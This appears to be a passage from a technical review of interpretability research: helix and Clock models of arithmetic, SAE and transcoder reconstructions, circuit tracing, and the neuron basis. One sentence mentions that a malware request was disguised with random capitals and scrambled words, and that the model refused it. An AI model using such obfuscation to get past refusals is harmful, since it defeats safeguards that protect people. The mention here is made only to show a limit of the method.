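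They first looked for regularities in how GPT-J's activations change from one number to the next. Along the direction with the most variance, the activations rose roughly in proportion to the number. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, also found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because our number system is decimal. Their formula for the activation at a number $a$ is

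$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\right].$$

The activation is a weighted sum of nine fixed vectors in activation space. The vectors are the columns of the matrix $C$, and the weights are the entries of $B(a)$. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix, and here four circles share one line.

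| Number | Linear term | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 | (−1, 0) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.13, 0.99) |
| 37 | 37 | (−1, 0) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.68, 0.73) |

The formula therefore predicts that 27 and 37, which share their last digit, differ only along the line and the largest circle.

To fit $C$ at a given layer, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activations at the first number's token to their top 100 principal components. They then used linear regression to predict these components from $B(a)$, and mapped the result back to the full activation space.

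### Patching in the fitted activation

Suppose the clean prompt is 27 + 15 and the corrupted prompt is 64 + 15. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, but overwrites the activation at 64 with the one that the formula gives for 27. The score is the rise in the logit of the clean answer, 42:

$$\text{gain} = \text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(a+b) - \text{logit}_{\text{corrupted}}(a+b).$$

The table shows the average gain over 100 pairs of prompts for addition, and the gains for five other tasks. Each gain is from the layer where that type of patch works best.

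| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
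| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix achieves 86% of the gain from patching in the real activation. The polynomial also has nine terms, so the number of terms can't explain the helix's result. The principal components have an advantage over the helix because they come from the clean prompt's real activation, while the helix formula receives only the number. They still do worse than the helix on addition, presumably because the directions in which activations vary most aren't always the ones later layers use.

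This measure follows a single logit, so a patch that made every number more likely would also score well. To control for this, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the numbers in shuffled order. Patching it in no longer had a relevant effect, so the shape of the formula alone doesn't produce the gain. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the remaining 20%, and it still outperformed the principal components. In another test, they fitted a helix with only the period of 100 to numbers that don't end in 3. The real activations for 3, 13 and so on landed about where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation, which is evidence that the helix is necessary for addition as well as sufficient.

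The formula does have a limited range. GPT-J's activations change abruptly at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to need a different fit.

### The same activation in other tasks

The helix performs worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may contain structure that a helix doesn't capture.

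GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its activation at a number can't depend on what follows. The prompts for addition and division contain the same words before the number, so the activation at 27 is identical in both, although later layers use it differently.

The helix achieves 83% of the full gain on division, close to its 86% on addition. The principal components overtake it on division, improving from 74% to 96%. The polynomial, which has no repeating waves, improves from 37% to 83%. This is plausibly because the last digit always matters in addition, while division by 5 depends mostly on the number's overall size, which smooth curves and high-variance directions capture well.

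The helix does worse on multiplication by 1.5, achieving only 66% of the full gain. For x − a = 0, the helix and the principal components both reach about 70%, so neither contains everything the model uses. The remainder task is a weak test because even the real activation raises the logit by only 0.98. The helix is therefore nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction, but this doesn't show that it fully describes how GPT-J represents numbers.

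### The Clock algorithm

These patches test how GPT-J represents the numbers it will add. Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose that it adds them using the "Clock" algorithm. Earlier researchers had described this algorithm in tiny transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around at a fixed number, as on a clock face.

On a dial with ten positions, 7 is at an angle of 252° and 8 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°. That position is 5, the last digit of 15. Doing this on several dials and combining the results gives the full answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the dials protect against noise. When they added numbers using only the best-fitting straight line through GPT-J's activations, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, although the line fitted with an $R^2$ of 0.997. GPT-J gets more than 80% of the same sums right.

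Their evidence comes from the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer:

- **Attention heads:** Twenty of GPT-J's 448 heads provide 84% of the effect of patching all heads. Eleven of them mostly bring in the helices for a and b.
- **MLPs:** The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 look more and more like a helix for a + b. Later MLPs mostly turn this helix into logits for the answer.
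- **Neurons:** About 1% of the neurons are enough to solve 80% of the prompts when the rest are mean-ablated. Replacing the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b keeps roughly 75% of their performance.

The evidence is weakest at the step that gives the algorithm its name. Adding two angles requires products, as in

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b,$$

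and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. A helix for a + b would also appear if the model found the answer in some other way and then stored it in its usual format for numbers. They note that small transformers sometimes use a rival method, the "Pizza" algorithm, and that the helix for a + b fits Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models.

GPT-J's mistakes are evidence that it represents the answer periodically, but they don't show how it computes the answer. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% are too high by 10. Answers that were too low by 10 weren't more common when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against failures to carry as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these mistakes to the later step that turns the helix into logits.

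### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that language models instead do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, each of which makes certain answers a little more likely. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it raises the logits of the correct answer, 158, and of nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to a particular remainder, and the correct answer ends up with the highest logit because more of these neurons raise it.

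They first found a circuit for the four basic operations with an average faithfulness of 0.96. Within it, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough for high performance. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers. They could classify 91% of the important neurons this way.

They then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, more than it did on other prompts. Removing neurons for several of the rules that apply to a prompt did much more damage than removing the same number for rules that don't apply.

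These tests show that the classification predicts which neurons matter for which prompts. But the researchers chose the types of rule by looking at activation patterns, and they removed neurons instead of replacing them with the values the rules predict. A neuron can matter for even numbers without the rule "the first number is even" capturing everything the neuron contributes. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test with fitted neurons is stricter in this respect.

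The two accounts also overlap. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 3 follows a simple rule, and its activity also repeats with a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features are real but regard them as part of a larger collection. It is still disputed whether the neurons jointly carry out one general method of adding or only provide enough separate hints to single out the answer.

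### Days of the week on a circle

The same question arises for days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts like "Two days from Monday is". To change Monday to another day, they built an activation from the new day's label alone. If $\alpha$ numbers the days, the label's position on the circle is

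$$c(\alpha) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the day's activation to this circle. The constructed activation has the new day's position on the circle and the average value in every other direction, so it contains no information about the original day.

In early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new day. It usually worked better than copying only the top five principal components. However, copying only those components left the rest of the original activation in place, which could still favour the old day. Engels and colleagues also inserted points inside and outside the circle, and found that the model's answer depended on the point's angle.

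The experiment shows that the model can use the circle to identify the day named in the prompt, but not that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B instead uses ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it first adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February.

They used DAS to find the subspace that holds the result, then patched that subspace between tasks. Moving the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". Across such patches, the model was about as accurate as it normally is on months. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it output 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these patches gave the predicted sum, if answers with an extra hundred are counted as correct.

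A sum of 3 and a sum of 15 both lead to March, yet they produced different numbers when patched into addition. If the model had rotated around a circle of twelve months, it would have lost this difference. The circle for the answer also doesn't appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although the answer is already present after layer 18.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the layer's other neurons instead reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Each neuron responds to certain combinations of inputs, as in the heuristics account. But within a group, their outputs add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum, as the Clock account predicts. For this model, the two accounts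 seem to describe the same neurons, the heuristics account individually and the Clock account collectively.

To change the answer by setting these angles directly, Feucht and colleagues had to make the periodic components ten times longer than in the original activation. They take this as a sign that the components alone may be unable to override the rest of the model's computation.

### Between the known points

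A fitted curve also gives activations for values between those used to fit it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) draws a smooth curve through Llama-3.1-8B's average activation for each day. Moving an activation along this curve took the model's most likely answer through the days in order. When the activation instead moved in a straight line between two days, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent.

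Distances along the curve also correlated with distances along a similar curve through the model's output probabilities, at 0.99 for days and 0.999 for ages. Straight-line distances gave correlations of 0.89 and 0.36. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, likewise report that the model's output changed smoothly when they moved between average activations for concepts such as temperature.

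However, a smooth path through the days of the week doesn't mean that the model uses the points between them. Wurgaft and colleagues changed activations in layer 28, close to the output. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved around the circle in layer 2 of the same model and found that the output changed little near each day and quickly in between.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a point between Wednesday and Thursday might represent a time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation toward Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of when a train leaves by less than 0.02 hours,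 while an equally large change along a separate early-to-late direction changed it by one to two hours. The circle therefore compactly describes seven points, but the curve between them doesn't seem to represent time.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's held-out numbers are a better test of interpolation. The model actually processes a held-out number such as 93, so the formula's prediction for it can be wrong.

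### Counting characters and comparing numbers

Some models seem to compute with curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line and work out whether the next word will fit.

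The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A straight-line fit also predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a good linear fit doesn't rule out a curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially hurt predictions only where the next token was a line break.

In a finer test, they took a line with 42 characters and replaced that count's average activation with another count's, as in the edit from Mary to Alice. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This supports the claim that these dimensions hold the count, but the inserted vectors were recorded averages, so the patch doesn't test an equation for the curve. The evidence that the model uses the curve's shape comes from its attention heads, some of which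 rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the end of the line is a certain distance away.

In other tasks, a model may represent numbers on a curve but use only one direction of that representation. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. Its activations for numbers are curved, but patching a single direction at the first number had the predicted effect in 94% of held-out cases. For example, patching this direction from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 should make the model answer 3, because the patch makes the model treat the first number as larger without changing its value.

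An attention head copies this information to the second number's position, where the two numbers occupy nearly perpendicular directions:

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2).$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a strength. Patching this plane worked as well as patching the entire 3,584-dimensional activation at the next layer. Six neurons in layer 14 then respond to limited ranges of numbers or compare numbers within those ranges, and six in layer 15 help combine the results into an overall comparison.

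This contrasts with addition in GPT-J, where the circles alone achieved most of the helix's gain. The periodic terms are useful for finding a last digit, but a comparison depends mainly on a quantity that increases with the number. Hindupur and colleagues found some of these directions with DAS, which can overfit. With only 16 examples, it scored 100% on the data used for fitting but 69% on new data, so they used 128 examples. They claim only that the directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that they are necessary.

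## Replacing activations with sparse dictionary reconstructions

A fitted formula covers one kind of input, such as numbers or days of the week. Researchers want SAEs to cover any text, without anyone naming the variables first. To test an SAE, they run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token.

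### Loss recovered

The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often turn it into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

This recovery score uses $L_{\text{zero}}$, the loss after setting the activations to zero, as its baseline. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, so $L_{\text{zero}}$ is very high and even a poor reconstruction scores well.

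In this invented example, the original loss is 2.00 and zeroing the activations raises it to 12.00.

| Loss with the reconstruction | Loss recovered | Training compute for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 46% |
| 2.20 | 98% | 8% |
| 3.00 | 90% | 0.07% |

The last column gives the share of the original training compute that would produce a model with the same loss. The calculation assumes that a model trained with a share $c$ of the compute has a loss of $1.70 + 0.30\,c^{-0.2}$, where 1.70 is the limit below which more training cannot reduce the loss. For a loss of 2.20, $c^{-0.2} = 0.50/0.30$, so $c = 0.6^5 \approx 0.08$. A score of 98% can therefore mean that the model now predicts text no better than one trained with a thirteenth of the compute.

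In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed measuring reconstruction quality by the compute needed to train a model with the same loss. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, loss recovered was 98.2%, but GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

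In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs is usually equivalent to losing 90% to 99% of the compute, or more. Studying how latents in different layers interact would require inserting several SAEs at once, which could mean losing even more. Neel Nanda replied that it's hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model, which makes the conversion uncertain. In the example above, changing the exponent from 0.2 to 0.15 lowers the result from 8% to 3%.

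Braun and colleagues' split weights scored similarly, at about 12%, but that test covered weights throughout a small model, not activations at a single layer.

Loss also doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong tokens. If the right token keeps its probability of 0.5 but the rest moves from sensible alternatives to absurd ones, the loss stays the same, while the KL divergence changes.

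### What is in the error term

Replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions can change its predictions more than random errors of the same size do. Wes Gurnee found this in GPT-2 small in 2024, and *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) discusses the result. For each activation, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the activation. Inserting the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as inserting the random points, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, so it didn't depend on errors at different tokens reinforcing each other. The gap also varied a lot, with many reconstructions changing predictions about as much as a typical random point and others far more.

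Whether SAE errors have an abnormally large effect depends on the random errors used for comparison. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) introduced an improved baseline for random directions and found that the effect of SAE errors was no longer abnormally high.

A baseline can matter this much because a network doesn't respond equally to all directions. Suppose later layers respond to only 100 of an activation's 768 dimensions. An error in a uniformly random direction has, on average, about 13% of its squared length in those dimensions. If an SAE error of the same length has 50% there, and the increase in loss is proportional to the squared length in those dimensions, the SAE error raises the loss almost four times as much. Real activations presumably vary most in directions that matter to the network, and an imperfect copy will tend to have its errors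 there too, which helps explain the loss SAE errors cause but doesn't reduce it.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* asks how much of the error can be predicted from the activation itself. We can write the error as

$$x - \hat{x} = Mx + c + n,$$

where $M$ and $c$ give the best linear prediction and $n$ is what remains. The study found that about half of the error vector was linearly predictable, as was more than 90% of its length.

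Some ordinary failures would produce errors that are predictable from $x$. If the dictionary lacks a direction $v$ of length 1 that the network uses, the missing part is roughly $(v \cdot x)\,v$, which is a linear function of $x$. An SAE that returns $0.9x$ leaves an error of $0.1x$, which is also linear. This shrinkage does occur, and Gao and colleagues attribute it to the penalty on the sum of the strengths, which they avoided by using top-k SAEs.

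The remainder $n$ seems different because it contains fewer features that the SAE hasn't learned, and SAEs trained on it do worse. One proposed explanation is that the SAE introduces part of this error itself. If so, that part doesn't correspond to anything missing from the network's representation, and adding latents may not remove it. Larger SAEs also had high reconstruction error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves fitted much better with a floor on the reconstruction error, and suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise.

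### Transcoders

Even a perfect SAE would describe only the activation at one place in the network, not the computation that produced it. This makes circuits hard to trace through an MLP, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An SAE latent is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so the path from one latent to the next runs through all of them.

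A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation instead. It reads the MLP's input $x$ and tries to predict its output $y$ using a few latents:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

Transcoders make it easy to calculate how latents in different layers interact, without tracing the effect through thousands of neurons. Suppose a latent in layer 3 has strength 2 and writes the vector $d$, and a latent in layer 5 reads the direction $e$. If $d \cdot e = 0.3$, the first latent directly adds $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ to the input of the second.

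The transcoder could still compute the output differently from the MLP. So a transcoder can misdescribe not only what an activation contains, as an SAE can, but also how the network computed it.

### A substitute for every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a substitute for all of a model's MLPs at once. Their work at Anthropic used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

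$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers plus a penalty for using many latents. The largest version for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

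Running the whole substitute, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model, takes three steps at each layer:

1. Compute attention as usual from the current residual stream.
2. Compute the layer's latents, and add up the contributions to this layer from its own latents and those of earlier layers.
3. Add that sum to the residual stream in place of the real MLP output.

An error in an early layer changes the input to later attention heads and latents, so they receive activations unlike any in the transcoder's training data. The largest version for the research model had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so that easy continuations did not inflate the score. The test is demanding for the MLP reconstructions because an error anywhere can change the prediction,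 but the original attention heads still move all the information between tokens.

The cross-layer design risks leaving out steps in the original model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven latents about Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into latents in the first layer. This is easier to read, but inaccurate if the original model builds up the signal step by step.

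### Restoring exact agreement on one prompt

A substitute that disagrees with the original half the time can't directly explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant:

$$\hat{y}^\ell + \left(y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell\right) = y^\ell.$$

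They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token attends to each earlier one) and the residual stream's rescaling factors at their recorded values. On that prompt, every activation and logit now matches the original exactly.

This match is no evidence for the explanation, because the equation holds for any reconstruction. A dictionary of random vectors would match just as well, with larger error terms. Even small errors on one prompt wouldn't show that the explanation is right. Suppose a component squares its input, and the input is 3. If we explain the component as tripling its input, we get 9 with no error. If we explain it as doubling its input, we get 6 and need an error term of 3 to reach 9. When the input rises to 4, the real output is 16, but the first explanation gives 12 and the second gives 8 + 3 = 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation,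 which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

The local model lets researchers draw a graph of how the answer arose. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the output logits. With attention and rescaling frozen, each node's effect on a later latent is the node's strength times a fixed weight, and these effects add up to the latent's input. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because the explanation doesn't account for them.

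Researchers can therefore measure how much of the output depends on errors. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from latents and 20% from errors, and those latents get 75% of their input from tokens and 25% from errors. Then only 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the output traces back to the tokens without passing through an error node, even though the explanation covers at least 75% of the input at each step.

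Ameisen and colleagues report both kinds of score for a prompt ending in "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The graph accounted for 80% of the important inputs to its nodes, but scored only 61% on the end-to-end measure. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 78% and 37%. Longer chains probably explain much of the drop between the two measures, since each link can introduce errors.

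On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. For example, when someone disguised a request for malware with random capitals and scrambled words, almost all the nodes on the disguised tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

Freezing attention hides other mechanisms. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows the earlier "Sally" contributing to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt", which is the step induction heads perform. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly shows the model copying the letter "B" but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer.

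### Changing latents to test the graph

The match on the original prompt is guaranteed, so the evidence has to come from changing the original model. Ameisen and colleagues select a group of related latents, change their strengths, and insert the altered contributions into the original model's MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then check whether later latents and the model's final output change as the graph predicts.

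For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 + 9 = 18 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation into paths more than they support this explanation of the last-digit path.

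Across 20 prompts, they removed each latent in the graph one at a time. One latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. The strength of the whole local model's response was harder to predict. When they perturbed the local and original models in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, especially in the size of the changes.

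These tests are easier to pass than they look. Suppose the graph shows that latent A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of the answer. With attention frozen, A's direct effect on B follows from the same fixed weights that produced the graph, so the test is almost certain to confirm it. Only the later effects on C and the answer could show that the graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original strength, because setting them to zero had too little effect on the answer. They suspect that the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

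### Good reconstructions without the right features

Researchers use interventions to test a dictionary after training, but they train it mostly to reconstruct activations. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation would meet this goal but be useless.

It is hard to check whether practical SAEs find the right parts in a language model, because nobody knows what the right parts are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generated artificial activations from known parts in *SynthSAEBench*. Their main dataset has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of about 34 active features and a constant. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that, for example, "poodle" can be active only if "dog" is.

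They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each, which is fewer than the number of true features. They expect the same to hold for language models. They matched each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction, then measured how well the latent detected that feature using the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

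Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that the first part of the dictionary gives a usable reconstruction on its own, recovered the features best, though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Their F1 score peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained on the true labels.

A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the dictionary vector that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. This can select a feature that isn't present. Suppose the true features have directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71), and the activation contains A and B at strength 1, so it is (1, 1). The SAE picks C first because its dot product with the activation is 1.41, compared with 1 for A and B. A single latent for C, at strength 1.41, then reconstructs the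 activation perfectly, even though the activation was made from A and B.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of such overfitting when they represented the same features in fewer dimensions, which makes the features' directions overlap more. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features worse, while the other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well.

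Although real activations may have structure that this dataset lacks, the artificial features are directions that add together, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore conclude that the failures come from the SAEs and their training, and that SAEs could fail on language models even if this assumption were true there.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compared dictionaries trained from different random starting points on the activations of a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when the dictionaries were no more alike than random ones. They grew more alike over more than 1,000 further passes, until their average similarity was 2.44 times the random level. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports near-random agreement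 between dictionaries when training is short. A researcher who stopped training once the reconstruction error levelled off could get parts that a second run would not find.

A good reconstruction doesn't even require a trained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) compared SAEs for trained language models with SAEs for models with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds of SAE had similar reconstruction scores, and their latents were about equally easy to explain with automatic methods.

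### Using the network's own neurons

Some researchers now question whether a learned dictionary is needed at all. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so (leaving out any constant term)

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i.$$

This sum is exact without an error term because the neurons are the parts the network uses. As with the local replacement model, an exact match is not evidence for the explanation. The useful questions are how many neurons a researcher can leave out and whether anyone can understand the rest.

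Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that transcoders substantially outperformed a baseline that kept only the strongly active neurons. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used the neurons to trace circuits. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argued that researchers had misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that they can study networks directly, without training a second model.

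Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" MLPs. They set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They call the effect on the model's capabilities modest, but it looks larger when measured in training compute. On the invented scaling curve used earlier, raising a loss of 2.00 by 2.9% corresponds to training with about 41% of the compute.

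The result also covers only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. An explanation of what the largest model does at one token would therefore have to cover about 20 times as many parts.

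A short list of neurons would not help much if each neuron did many unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or less of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

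One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a question about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatically written description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

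## Rebuilding activations from written explanations

Researchers often describe a latent or a neuron in words, such as "active on legal terms". They can test this description as they would a formula, by building activations from it. This requires first converting the words into numbers, which a language model does in the experiments below.

### Predicting latents from their explanations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, trained a transcoder on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The transcoder has 32,768 latents, and 32 of them are active at any token. Paulo and Belrose then replaced its encoder with text:

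1. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a one-sentence explanation of it.
2. Llama 3 8B reads this explanation and a new passage, then rates from 0 to 9 how well the passage's last token fits. The prediction is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gives each.
3. After a calibration step, the 32 latents with the highest predictions stay active and the rest become zero.
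4. The transcoder's decoder turns these strengths into a vector, which replaces the MLP's output.

Unlike an SAE's encoder, Llama never sees the activation it is helping to replace.

The calibration is necessary because Llama gives far too many latents a rating above zero. For each latent $j$, quantile normalisation replaces a prediction $p$ with the real strength of the same rank:

$$\tilde{f}_j = F_{j,\,\text{real}}^{-1}\left(F_{j,\,\text{predicted}}(p)\right),$$

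where $F(p)$ is the share of values at or below $p$. An average latent is active at 32 in 32,768 tokens, or about one in 1,000. The calibration therefore keeps roughly the top 0.1% of Llama's predictions for that latent and sets the others to zero. How often a latent is active, and how strongly, now comes from recorded activations. The explanation only has to put the passages in the right order.

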